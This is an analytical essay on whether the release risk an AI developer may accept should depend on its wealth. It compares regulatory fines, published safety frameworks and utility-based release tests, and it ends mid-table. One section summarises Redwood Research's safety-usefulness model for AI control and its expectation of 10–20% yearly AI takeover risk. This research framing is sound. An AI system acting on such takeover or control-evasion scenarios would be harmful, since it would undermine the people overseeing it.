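# Should the risk an AI developer may take with a release depend on its resources?

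## What it means to adjust release risk for a developer's resources

Companies that build advanced AI models differ greatly in wealth, and many of them must decide whether to release a new model that might help somebody do serious harm. Should a poorer developer accept more risk than a richer one, less, or the same? And should laws and industry standards correct for the difference? Few writers on AI governance have addressed these questions directly. Most of the relevant arguments come from the economics of accidents and from safety law, which deal with the same problem for factories, airlines and drivers.

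Suppose two developers have trained models with the same abilities, and each must decide whether to release its model. One has $100 million in assets and the other has $10 billion. Releasing a model means making it available outside the company, whether through an interface, to selected users, or as weights (the model's numerical parameters) that anyone can download. Resources also include revenue, staff and computing power, and a developer can have a lot of one and little of another. A start-up, for example, can hold a great deal of cash and earn almost nothing.

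### Harm, tolerance and limits

The *expected harm* of a release is the probability of each harmful outcome multiplied by its size, summed over the outcomes. With invented figures, suppose the model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of enabling a cyberattack that costs the public $20 billion, and a 2% chance of enabling frauds that cost $50 million. Then

expected harm = 0.0001 × $20 billion + 0.02 × $50 million = $2 million + $1 million = $3 million.

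Nothing in this sum refers to the developer. But $3 million is 3% of what the smaller company owns and 0.03% of what the larger one owns, and that hundredfold gap is what a correction for resources would act on. (If the cyberattack actually happened, neither company could pay for it.)

A *risk tolerance* is the most risk a developer is willing to accept in a release. A *risk limit* is the most that a regulator or a shared standard allows. Writers on AI risk use these terms loosely. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists the two as names for one thing, while *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems. The distinction matters here because a company can reasonably consider its own finances when it decides what it is willing to do,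 but it is much less obvious that a regulator should consider them when deciding what the company may do.

A *coverage threshold* is a level of revenue, computing power or company size above which a legal duty applies. It does not limit how much risk a developer may take. Koessler and colleagues make this point about computing-power thresholds, which they would use only as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look.

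### Four things a rule could adjust

"Adjusting for resources" could mean changing the risk a developer may accept, the safeguards it must have, the penalty it pays for a breach, or the paperwork it must file. The table applies each adjustment to the two developers, again with invented figures.

| What changes | Same rule for both | Rule adjusted for resources |
|---|---|---|
| Risk accepted | Expected harm of at most $3 million per release | Expected harm of at most 0.03% of assets: $30,000 for the smaller, $3 million for the larger |
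| Safeguards | The same monitoring and the same security | Spending of 0.5% of assets: $500,000 and $50 million |
| Penalty | $1 million per violation | 1% of assets per violation: $1 million and $100 million |
| Paperwork | A full risk report and an outside reviewer | A short form for the smaller developer |

The adjusted rule for risk in the table is stricter for the poorer developer, as someone worried about firms that cannot pay for the damage they do would want. An adjusted rule could just as easily be more lenient toward the poorer developer. Someone who thinks a dollar of profit matters more to a struggling company might choose that rule.

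Legislators can adopt one row of the table without the others. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case, California's SB 53. Under that law, large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and a company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Whether a developer has to publish depends on its size, but the maximum fine does not. If the law applied to both developers, the maximum would be 1% of the smaller developer's assets and 0.01% of the larger one's.

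Fines set at a flat rate per violation can also grow very large, whatever the offender's wealth. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) records a New Mexico case in which Meta had to pay $5,000 per violation, $375 million in all, for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms. The case did not concern the release of a model, but a fine of that size for a release would be under 4% of the larger developer's assets and nearly four times the smaller developer's.

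Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has proposed a concession to smaller developers on paperwork. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it recommends that outside bodies decide which companies must submit a safety analysis, and it asks in a footnote that they spare smaller developers "unnecessary compliance burden". But the safeguards it recommends for the whole industry don't depend on a company's size. They are the same for any "frontier developer" at a given level of capability.

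In practice, though, exempting a developer from paperwork can effectively exempt it from the risk limit too. A developer that never has to write a risk analysis may never find out how much risk it is taking, and nobody outside will find out either.

### Three questions about money

People who argue about resources and risk often mix up three questions: how much risk to itself the developer can bear, how much risk it may impose on others, and whether it can pay for the safeguards.

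*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) takes the term "risk bearing capacity" from an international engineering standard. It means how much risk an organisation can take without endangering its stability or its long-term goals. This depends on wealth. A failed launch that costs $50 million is a minor loss for the larger developer but takes half the smaller one's assets. Tests that treat a release as a gamble with the developer's own money, whether risk-neutral or based on the logarithm of wealth, start from this idea.

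How much risk a company may impose on others is a separate matter. Koessler and colleagues leave business risk out of their analysis to concentrate on harm to society, and the limits they cite from other industries do not refer to the operator's finances. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Campos and colleagues argue that regulators should set the equivalent figure for AI through a democratically legitimate process, and that developers should state and document their own until then.

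Suppose that protecting the model's weights against theft costs $30 million, which is 30% of the smaller developer's assets and 0.3% of the larger one's. The smaller company may be unable to find the money, but that has no bearing on whether the people whom a stolen model would endanger should accept the danger. The company could instead wait, release the model to a few hundred vetted users, or sell it to somebody who can guard it. Cost is still a legitimate consideration. Koessler and colleagues say that anyone setting a threshold has to decide how much weight to give the cost of mitigation, as well as how to weigh harms against benefits and how to deal with uncertainty. One common criterion, "as low as reasonably practicable", already includes cost.

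People who argue badly about this tend to answer one of these questions and claim to have answered another. A developer that says "We are large enough to absorb the loss" is describing its own exposure, but most of the loss from a catastrophic misuse would fall on other people. A developer that says "We are too small to afford that level of security" is describing its budget. Neither claim settles how much risk the public should accept.

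### When two releases are "the same"

The two developers' models have identical abilities, but releasing them would almost certainly not carry the same expected harm. That harm also depends on how many people use the model, what access they get and how well the company guards the weights.

As a rough illustration, suppose each user has a 1 in 10 million chance per year of misusing the model in a way that does $10 million of damage. The expected harm is then $200,000 a year for the smaller developer, with 200,000 users, and $100 million for the larger, with 100 million users. If the larger developer spends heavily on monitoring and stops 95% of the misuse, its expected harm falls to $5 million a year, still 25 times the smaller developer's. But if the smaller developer published its weights, its expected harm could be the higher of the two, because it could no longer count its users, monitor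 them or withdraw the model.

A developer's resources therefore already affect the expected harm of a release. A rich developer reaches more people, which raises expected harm, but can also buy better protection, which lowers it. Rules that require more monitoring from the larger company because it has more users are a response to expected harm, and they would make sense even if both companies had the same amount of money. *Normalising for resources*, in the strict sense, is any adjustment that remains after accounting for the difference in expected harm.

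The unit of the limit also matters. One accident per billion flight-hours is a rate, so an airline that flies a hundred times as much as another is allowed a hundred times as many expected accidents. A limit per user would likewise allow a more popular AI developer to cause more total harm, while a limit per release would be much stricter for that developer.

Existing AI standards allow either reading. Sixteen companies promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to define thresholds for intolerable risk. They can base these on model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or deployment contexts, according to the wording of the commitments quoted in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025). Most chose capabilities. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises the resulting thresholds because companies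 often don't make clear whether they are judging the model alone or the model in its setting, for example in the hands of a novice or an expert attacker. A threshold based only on capabilities would treat the two developers identically, but one based on estimated risk might treat them differently.

### What developers say about the risk they accept

Hardly any developers state their risk tolerance in usable form, so it would currently be hard to detect whether they adjust it for wealth. The most detailed evidence comes from Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, who graded the published safety frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025. They scored each framework from 0 to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

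To score well on risk tolerance, a company had to state the maximum risk it would accept in each domain, ideally as probability combined with severity, and explain how it set that maximum. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16%, xAI 13%, and the rest below 10%. Meta earned its score mainly by describing the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from automated scams.

The few available numbers all concern severity. xAI's threshold for malicious use is more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or badly injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Neither definition includes an acceptable probability, which is needed to calculate expected harm. For example, $200 billion in damage would meet OpenAI's definition whether its probability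 was one in a million, for an expected loss of $200,000, or one in fifty, for an expected loss of $4 billion.

Stelling and colleagues graded companies' documents, and they acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it publishes, so a low score does not prove recklessness. They also graded a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published an assessment using SaferAI's categories. Its panel of seven experts gave letter grades, which can't be converted into the earlier percentages. Anthropic got the highest grade for safety frameworks, a B-, while DeepSeek and Mistral, which have published no framework, got an F. In a separate compliance document, Anthropic counts a risk as systemic if it could cause more than 50 deaths in a single incident or $1 billion of financial damage,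 which is again a measure of severity. The institute still recommends that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta set measurable thresholds tied to risk.

None of the tolerance statements that Stelling and colleagues quote mentions the company's own assets, revenue or headcount. When money comes up, it is usually the attacker's. Meta observes that "financial constraints may become less of a barrier to misuse", and Anthropic worries about weapons teams with millions of dollars to spend. Anthropic's footnote about smaller developers comes closest to mentioning company size, but it concerns compliance.

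The twelve companies differ enough in resources for the question to arise. They include Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA as well as start-ups such as Magic and Cohere. Figures listed by the Future of Life Institute give some idea of the scale near the top. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, and in July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic and OpenAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. Each of these sums is larger than the total assets of the smaller developer in the example.

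Framework scores do not follow wealth closely. G42, an Emirati company, got 24%, ahead of Google DeepMind at 20% and Amazon and Microsoft at 18% (SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so its score calls for some caution). Magic and Cohere were near the bottom. But Alibaba Cloud, part of a very large company, has published no framework, so the cost of writing one can't fully explain weak or missing frameworks. Stelling and colleagues made a small adjustment for resources when they stopped giving credit for research papers and model documentation, partly because companies publish such different amounts that the old method could favour larger ones. They kept the same 65 criteria for every company.

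Developers do adjust for what their competitors release. The older Anthropic policy allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor had already released something equally dangerous without them, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". OpenAI has a similar clause. Both are based on *marginal risk*, the risk a release adds to what already exists. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company also commits to matching a competitor's more effective safeguards if it can do so at similar cost.

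A marginal-risk clause could easily favour the poorer developer, even though it never mentions money. Companies with less computing power tend to reach a given capability later, when the leaders' models are already out, so their releases add little risk. But the result depends heavily on the baseline, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that developers use several, including human performance, competitors' models and the company's own previous model. The smaller developer's release may add a lot of risk compared with its own last model, but hardly any compared with what the $10 billion company released the year before.

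## Risk-neutral and log-utility tests of a release

Suppose for now that only the developer bears the losses if a release goes wrong. This is unrealistic, but it isolates the effect of the developer's wealth on the decision.

Let W be the developer's wealth, its assets minus its debts. If it releases the model, it gains G with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p. If it holds the model back, its wealth stays at W. How high can p be before the developer should hold back?

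A *risk-neutral* developer judges a gamble by its expected gain alone, so it releases the model when

(1 − p) × G − p × L ≥ 0, which means p ≤ G / (G + L).

If G is $10 million and L is $90 million, the limit is 10%. W does not appear in the formula, so the developer with $100 million and the one with $10 billion should both release at any risk up to 10%. That may seem odd, because a failure would cost the smaller developer 90% of what it owns and the larger one 0.9%.

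*Log utility* takes that difference into account. It values wealth by its natural logarithm, so that equal percentage changes matter equally: going from $100 million to $110 million counts for as much as going from $10 billion to $11 billion. Daniel Bernoulli proposed the function in 1738 to explain why people will pay only a small sum to play a game of chance whose expected winnings are infinite. A developer with log utility releases the model when the expected logarithm of its wealth is at least as high as it would be without the release:

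(1 − p) × ln(W + G) + p × ln(W − L) ≥ ln W.

Subtracting ln W from both sides gives

(1 − p) × ln(1 + G/W) + p × ln(1 − L/W) ≥ 0,

and solving for p gives

p ≤ ln(1 + G/W) / [ln(1 + G/W) − ln(1 − L/W)].

For the smaller developer, ln(1.1) is 0.095 and ln(0.1) is −2.303, so the limit is 0.095 / 2.398, or about 4.0%. A developer with $1 billion could accept a 9.5% risk, and the one with $10 billion could accept 9.95%. Log utility therefore makes the poorer developer more cautious and the richest one almost risk-neutral.

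When the possible loss is a small fraction of the developer's wealth, log utility lowers the risk-neutral limit, in relative terms, by about half that fraction. For a developer with $1 billion, a $90 million loss is 9% of its wealth, so the limit falls by about 4.5%, from 10% to roughly 9.55%. This approximation is inaccurate for the smaller developer, which could lose nearly everything.

Even there, the correction is only a factor of 2.5. Nobody can currently estimate p, the probability of a serious failure, that precisely, so a developer's error in estimating p could easily be larger than the error from choosing the wrong test.

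The right value for W is also uncertain. A start-up might have $100 million in cash and a market valuation of $10 billion. If it has to pay for a failure in cash and can't borrow, its limit is 4.0%. Using the valuation gives a limit of 9.95%, but investors would probably lower that valuation after a failure, just when the company needed to sell shares.

### What log utility holds constant

Log utility normalises for resources in the sense that multiplying W, G and L by 100 leaves the limit unchanged, because W appears in the formula only in the ratios G/W and L/W. The smaller developer can accept a 4.0% chance of losing $90 million when the potential gain is $10 million, and the larger one can accept a 4.0% chance of losing $9 billion when the potential gain is $1 billion.

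The larger developer has 100 times the assets of the smaller one but may take only 2.5 times as much risk with the same release. At its limit for the $90 million gamble, the smaller developer accepts an expected loss of $3.6 million and the larger one accepts $9.0 million. A rule that capped expected losses at a fixed percentage of assets would let the larger developer accept 100 times the expected loss of the smaller one. Log utility supports such a rule only if the possible gains and losses grow in proportion to the company's assets.

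Other utility functions also set limits that depend only on G/W and L/W. One is square-root utility, which is less averse to large losses than log utility and gives the smaller developer a limit of 6.7%. So this scaling property alone doesn't determine how much stricter the limit should be for a poorer developer.

A developer can even be averse to risk without its wealth making any difference. Exponential utility has the form −e^(−W/R), where R is an amount of money that sets how averse the developer is. The limit is then

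p ≤ (1 − e^(−G/R)) / (e^(L/R) − e^(−G/R)),

and W has dropped out. With R set at $100 million, the limit for the example is 6.1% at every level of wealth. An analyst could of course choose a larger R for a richer company, but the adjustment would then come from the analyst's choice of R.

The table applies all four functions to a release that gains $10 million or loses $90 million.

| Developer's wealth | Risk-neutral | Exponential (R = $100 million) | Square root | Log |
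|---|---|---|---|---|
| $90 million | 10% | 6.1% | 5.1% | 0% |
| $100 million | 10% | 6.1% | 6.7% | 4.0% |
| $1 billion | 10% | 6.1% | 9.8% | 9.5% |
| $10 billion | 10% | 6.1% | 9.98% | 9.95% |

This matters for one of the few concrete proposals for measuring an organisation's tolerance of AI risk. In *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric*, Sarmah, Li and colleagues (2024), who work at the investment firm BlackRock, look for a way to set limits such as how often a business should let a chatbot make things up. They note that little has been written about AI risk tolerance and suggest borrowing from behavioural finance. An organisation would present its decision-makers with hypothetical trade-offs between accuracy and errors, fit an exponential or logarithmic utility function to their answers, and use it to estimate how risk-averse they are.

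They present the two functions as alternatives and leave the details for later work. But an analyst who picks one has already decided whether wealth matters before asking any questions, because it is relevant under the logarithm but not under the exponential function. The answers could settle whether wealth matters only if the analyst asked about the same gamble at several levels of company wealth. Questions about accuracy and errors wouldn't be enough.

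### Repeated releases and the Kelly criterion

One argument for log utility rests on long-run growth, not on how people feel about money. In 1956 John Larry Kelly Jr., a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out how much a gambler should stake on each of a long series of favourable bets. His answer, the *Kelly criterion*, is to choose the stake that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Each bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by some factor, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Over many independent bets, the average logarithm of those factors approaches its expected value, so the gambler who maximises that value gets the highest long-run growth rate.

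Suppose the smaller developer makes 100 releases in a row, and each one either adds 10% to its wealth or takes away 90%. Each release has a 5% probability of failure, which is above the log-utility limit but well below the risk-neutral one, and an expected gain of 5%. The average wealth of a large number of such developers grows from $100 million to about $13 billion.

But the typical developer fails five times and finishes with $8.6 million. The average is so high because the 0.6% of developers that never fail end up with more than $1 trillion each and together hold over 60% of the total. If the probability of failure were 4.0%, the long-run growth rate would be zero. The log-utility limit is the point at which a developer that keeps repeating the same proportional gamble goes from growing to shrinking.

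Kelly's formula also gives the best size for the bet. In this example the developer risks $9 for every $1 it might gain, so the best share of wealth to stake is (1 − p) − 9p. At a 5% probability of failure, that is 50%. The smaller developer should therefore risk $50 million to gain about $5.6 million, so the full $90 million gamble is too big for it.

A developer can sometimes reduce the stake like this, for instance by releasing a model to a few hundred customers before opening it to everyone, but not if it publishes the weights.

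The Kelly argument assumes a long series of independent gambles with known odds. But a developer releases perhaps a handful of major models a year, each model differs from the last, and one bad failure could change the law or the market for all later releases. The long-run losses may also take many releases to appear. After ten releases at a 5% risk, 60% of the developers in the example would have had no failure and would have grown to $259 million. Their policy would look successful, though it would probably ruin them if they continued it.

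### Whether log utility suits a company

Economists usually justify log utility for a person by saying that each extra dollar adds less to that person's welfare. A company has no welfare of its own, and its shareholders can spread their money over many companies. Suppose an investor owns 1,000 developers with $100 million each, and each makes a single release at a 5% risk. About 950 of them gain $10 million and 50 lose $90 million, so the investor is about $5 billion better off. This investor would want them all to use the risk-neutral limit of 10%, and would miss out on that gain if they followed log utility and held back.

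That argument holds only if the failures are largely independent, and the worst AI failures might not be. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which a catastrophe caused by any one lab wipes out the commercial stake of every lab. Owning shares in all the labs would not protect an investor from such a catastrophe.

Managers also have their own money at stake when they decide on a release, so the risk they will accept can depend on their personal gains and losses rather than the company's wealth. Suppose an executive gets a $1 million bonus if the release succeeds and loses nothing if it fails. That executive gains on average from releasing at any risk short of certain failure. If failure would instead lose the executive $49 million in shares and future pay, and they are risk-neutral about their own finances, they would accept at most a 1 / (1 +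 49), or 2%, chance of failure.

Log utility also gives strange results near ruin. As wealth approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so no gain can justify any chance of losing everything. A developer with $90 million could not accept the example release at any probability of failure, even one in a billion. A developer with $90.01 million, which would have $10,000 left after the loss, could accept a 1.1% chance of failure. It is hard to believe that $10,000 would matter that much to a company that has just lost $90 million.

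Large harms make this a serious practical problem. If a developer had to pay the full $20 billion for the cyberattack in the earlier example, log utility would forbid both companies to release the model, however unlikely the attack was. A risk-neutral company that stood to gain $10 million would accept a risk of up to about 1 in 2,000. (In practice, bankruptcy would cap what either company paid, which causes other problems.) Under log utility, then, a developer's wealth affects how much risk it may take when the possible loss is moderate, but makes no difference when the harm is more than even the richer company owns.

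People who model AI companies and AI races disagree about which attitude to risk to assume. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a firm that chooses how widely to deploy AI so as to maximise profit, weighing productivity against cyberattacks. The firm spends nothing on AI-specific defence until the AI's capability, multiplied by a measure of how severe the losses are, passes a threshold. Its wealth plays no part in its decisions, so two firms with the same exposure would behave the same way even if one were richer.

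*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also assumes risk neutrality, though for two states racing to build artificial general intelligence. By contrast, *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) values a company's AI investments by adjusting expected return for the variability of outcomes and a coefficient of risk aversion. It warns that firms may underestimate both the variability and the coefficient during a wave of hype. Risk neutrality makes a model easier to solve, so its popularity is weak evidence that real companies are risk-neutral.

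There are decent defenses of log utility, or at least of something similar. The most convincing is that bankruptcy is expensive. Suppose the smaller developer could not keep going with the $10 million it would have left after a failure, and that closing down would also cost it $150 million in future profits. A risk-neutral owner would then compare a gain of $10 million with a loss of $240 million, which gives a limit of 10 / 250, or 4%, and happens to match the log-utility limit. The $10 billion developer would survive the failure, so its limit would stay at 10%.

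Expensive outside finance has a milder effect. If a failure forced the smaller developer to raise $60 million and each dollar raised cost it 50 cents in fees and lost value, the failure would cost an extra $30 million and the limit would drop to 7.7%.

*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) studies the same mechanism in general terms. Its decision-makers are risk-neutral but must stop permanently once their resources run out. When resources are low, they become cautious if they have a long time ahead, because running out would end all their future opportunities. If little time is left, they seek risk, because they have little future to lose and don't bear all the losses from a catastrophic failure. The paper assumes perfect rationality and reduces survival to staying above a budget threshold. Applied to start-ups, its result would mean that a poor developer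 with five years of funding should be cautious, while an equally poor developer with three months of funding might gamble. Log utility doesn't capture this difference, because the limit it sets depends on how much a company has, not on how long the company expects to last.

Caution also makes sense for founders with most of their money in one company. Suppose a founder owns 20% of the $100 million developer and has $2 million elsewhere, for a total of $22 million. The release would either add $2 million to that total or take away $18 million, and log utility gives a limit of 4.9%. If the founder had $200 million elsewhere, the limit would be 9.6%. A founder's caution can therefore make a company cautious, but because it depends on the founder's other wealth, two companies with identical assets could have very different risk tolerances.

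Together, these replies support a lower risk tolerance for a developer if a failure could bankrupt it or cut it off from funding. They don't support using log utility for every company, and they give hardly any reason to treat a $1 billion developer differently from a $10 billion one when the possible loss is $90 million.

### When holding back is also expensive

Both tests have assumed so far that a developer that holds back simply keeps what it has. In a competitive market it may lose customers, staff or investors to a rival. Call that loss Z. A risk-neutral developer now compares the release with losing Z, so its limit rises to

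p ≤ (G + Z) / (G + L).

If Z is $20 million, the limit goes from 10% to 30%. With log utility the formula becomes

p ≤ ln[(W + G) / (W − Z)] / ln[(W + G) / (W − L)],

which gives 13.3% for the smaller developer and 29.9% for the larger one.

The poorer developer is still more cautious if both face the same Z, but Z may differ between them. A large company with many products can miss one release without much trouble, while a start-up with a single product might lose most of its customers. If holding back cost the smaller developer $60 million and the larger one $20 million, the log-utility limits would be 42% for the smaller developer and 29.9% for the larger. The poorer company would then accept more risk, even though both use log utility and the release itself offers them the same gain and loss.

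Gan tries to measure how much this kind of pressure matters. The model covers the pace of research. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable, and there is no separate decision about release. In the baseline, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They would take 69 months under a common rule that served their joint interest.

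The racing labs move faster than the joint optimum for two reasons. They share the risk of catastrophe, so each of the three counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, and they compete for a commercial prize. To compare these effects, Gan asks how much an extra month of delay would have to reduce the cumulative hazard of catastrophe for a lab to wait. If a lab that discounts the future at 0.25% a month bore all the danger itself, it would wait for a reduction of 0.0025. Counting only a third of the danger triples that threshold to 0.0075. At the racing pace, another month of delay would reduce the hazard by 0.083, but the labs still don't wait. Gan attributes the rest of the gap to the contest for the prize.

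The result should be treated as an illustration. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put half of their computing power into research, and much of the result follows from that choice. The scenario also starts from a 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed, which Gan presents as an assumption, with 25% as the lower case.

Still, the same two forces would change the limit in the release example. If the developer bore only a third of the $90 million loss, its risk-neutral limit would rise from 10% to 25%. If holding back also cost it $20 million, the limit would rise to 75%. Moving from a $100 million company to a $10 billion one changes the log-utility limit by six percentage points, so who bears the loss and what a rival might do can easily matter more than the developer's wealth.

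### Trading usefulness for safety

A developer can also lower p before a release by spending money or time on safety. Redwood Research, a group that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they might be untrustworthy, models this decision in *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. In the model, a developer can make its AI safer only by making it less useful, and it will sacrifice only a limited amount of usefulness, which Redwood calls its "safety budget". Someone who wants more safety can therefore either invent techniques that make the AI safer for the same sacrifice or persuade the developer to sacrifice more.

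The simplest version of the model has what the post calls a rushed reasonable developer. It cares about catastrophe as much as anyone should but feels it has to keep moving, perhaps because a less careful competitor is a year behind. One measure of usefulness is how fast the developer progresses. If safety measures slow its work by 20%, a year's worth of progress takes 15 months, and the developer loses three months of its lead. It would still be ahead if it had started with a year's lead, but would fall behind if it had started with two months.

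Redwood Research concludes that such a developer will devote more resources to safety if it becomes more capable, as long as extra capability has diminishing returns. When a developer is already making a lot of progress, additional progress is worth less to it, so the developer loses less by giving some up.

Suppose a developer has C units of resources, spends x of them on safety, and values the outcome at ln(C − x) + ¼ ln(x). Its best choice is to spend 20% of C, so a developer with 100 units spends 20 and one with 10,000 units spends 2,000. The richer developer spends more because the resources left after safety spending have diminishing returns. If those returns did not diminish and the value were (C − x) + 20 ln(x), both developers would spend 20 units.

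In the log-utility test, by contrast, the richer developer accepted a higher probability of failure. Both results come from diminishing returns, but on different losses. In the log-utility test the developer loses its own money, which matters less to a rich company. In Redwood's model the catastrophe is equally bad however rich the developer is, while the progress given up to avoid it matters less to a richer developer. Wealth can therefore make a developer more or less tolerant of risk, depending on whether it worries mainly about losing its own money or about the catastrophe.

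Redwood adds that the effect will be weaker in practice than the simple model predicts, because advances spread between companies through products, new hires, conversations and hacking. A developer that gets ahead this way may soon have competitors close behind again. Gan finds that if capability findings spread instantly and completely, labs slow down to the coordinated pace, since no lab can get ahead of the others. The two claims are compatible. Leaks reduce the safety one developer can gain from its lead, but if every lab expected everything to leak, none would have much reason to race. Gan points out that real open releases are delayed and leave some research private, so actual labs are probably closer to the situation Redwood describes.

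Redwood Research also warns against relying on the model when outsiders push a developer towards safety. A company that wants to satisfy a regulator, the public or its own staff will pick the measures that please them most for the least cost, and those may do little to reduce the risk. A richer company could then spend more on "safety" without being much safer. Redwood doesn't expect a numerical risk limit to fix this. It expects AI companies to run roughly a 10% or 20% risk of an AI takeover per year, and thinks a company that claimed to meet a much lower limit would almost certainly have got its risk assessment wrong.

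*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some experimental evidence on whether being ahead makes people more careful. In the experiment, 338 participants were paired up and chose repeatedly between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a participant forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. But each Unsafe choice raised the participant's own chance of a setback if they won or tied the race, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The setback affected only the person who had taken the risk, so the experiment fits the assumption that the developer bears the loss.

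Neither of the two main planned tests came out as the authors expected. Participants chose Unsafe about as often with a maximum risk of 90% as with 60%, and their attitudes to risk, measured with a separate standard task, did not predict their choices. These results cast doubt on attempts to predict behaviour in a race from a utility function, logarithmic or otherwise, although the participants were individual volunteers, not companies.

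The clearest pattern in a further analysis of the data was that participants copied each other. An Unsafe choice by the opponent in one round raised the odds that a participant would choose Unsafe in the next by 80 to 90%. If both had played Safe in the previous round, being ahead made participants less likely to choose Unsafe, as one would expect from Redwood's argument. But this result is only just statistically significant when the analysis includes each participant's first choice (p = 0.048), and it isn't significant without it (p = 0.113). Among participants who had just played Unsafe, being ahead made another Unsafe choice slightly more likely, if anything. Both members of a pair also played by the same rules, so the experiment compared people who were ahead or behind in a race and never gave one of them more money to lose.

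## Whether a gain to a poorer developer should count for more

When the harm from a release falls on people outside the company, one argument for letting a poorer developer take more risk is that an extra dollar does more good for a poor person than for a rich one. A limit on the risk people may impose on others should weigh gains and losses by how much they matter to people's lives, not just add up dollars. So if two developers stand to gain the same sum, the poorer one may impose more expected harm to get it.

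One way to quantify this is log utility, which measures a gain by how much it raises the logarithm of wealth. A gain of $10 million is then worth ln(1.1), or 0.0953, to a developer with $100 million and ln(1.001), or 0.0010, to one with $10 billion. It counts about 95 times as much for the smaller developer. If a regulator let the larger developer impose $100,000 of expected harm for that gain, then by the same weights it would let the smaller one impose about $9.5 million.

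This is the opposite of the result under log utility when the developer bore its own loss. There, the smaller company had to be more cautious, because being poorer increased the weight of the loss more than the weight of the gain. When the public bears the harm, the developer's wealth affects only the weight of the gain.

The figure of 95 also depends on using log utility. Economists often use a wider family of functions in which the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to wealth raised to a power γ, and log utility is the case where γ is 1. Franzoni (2026) notes in *Efficient liability law with costly insurance* that estimates of γ for individuals run from roughly 0.2 to 4.5, and that US regulators conventionally use 1.4. At 0.2, the smaller developer's gain would count 2.5 times as much as the larger one's. At 1.4 the ratio would be about 590, and at 4.5 more than 800 million.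 By choosing γ from this range, a regulator could use welfare weights to defend almost any gap between the risks the two companies may take.

### Whose wealth a company's wealth is

The argument is about people, and a company's balance sheet is a poor guide to how rich anyone is. Some writers still apply the argument directly to companies. Schieren, in *Economic Efficiency and Damage Awards in Personal Injury Torts*, says that General Motors may lose less utility by paying $10 million than an injured person gains by receiving it. In his model, total welfare is highest when the last dollar of compensation takes as much utility from the injurer as it gives the victim.

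If a company and its victim had the same log utility function, that condition would hold only once they were equally rich. Someone with $100,000 left after an accident could then collect about $50 million from the smaller developer, however minor the injury. Schieren doesn't assume that they have the same function, but he offers no way to determine a car company's utility function.

Owners do have welfare, so we could compare the gains to them instead. Suppose ten investors with $1 billion each own the smaller developer, and a million savers with $200,000 each own the larger one through their pension funds. A $10 million gain to the smaller developer gives each investor $1 million, which raises the logarithm of their wealth by 0.001, or 0.01 for all ten together. The same gain to the larger developer gives each saver $10, which raises the logarithm of their wealth by 0.00005, or 50 for all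 the savers together. On these invented figures, the gain to the larger developer counts 5,000 times as much.

Ownership is mixed in practice, since venture funds invest pension money and founders of giant companies hold large stakes. The argument for giving more weight to a poorer developer's gain is strongest when the company's founder has little other money, but even that founder may be far richer than most of the people a release would endanger.

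Companies pose a similar difficulty in the economics of accidents. In *Tort Damages*, a survey of how courts should set compensation for injuries, Arlen (1998) says that many corporations may well be risk-neutral, though she thinks courts should treat some as risk-averse. She also warns that findings about individual injurers don't automatically apply to corporations, where an employee causes the harm but the company pays for it.

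### Who gains from a release and who is exposed

The weights also have to apply to the people who might be harmed. Suppose each of them has $100,000 and the harm consists of many small losses. Each dollar lost then counts as 0.00001 on the log scale. The smaller developer's gain of 0.0953 would justify $9,531 of expected harm, and the larger developer's would justify $100. If every dollar counted equally, each developer could impose $10 million of expected harm.

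So applying the weights consistently gives both developers a far stricter limit. The smaller one may still impose 95 times as much harm as the larger one, but hardly any model worth releasing would meet either limit. The limits are even stricter when harm is concentrated. One person who loses $90,000 out of $100,000 loses as much on the log scale as a crowd of people who together lose $230,000 in small amounts.

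Users also gain from a release, and counting their gains greatly changes the result. The table shows the most expected harm each developer could impose if the release earned it $10 million. The last row adds $5 million of benefits to users who have $100,000 each.

| What the test counts | Smaller developer | Larger developer |
|---|---|---|
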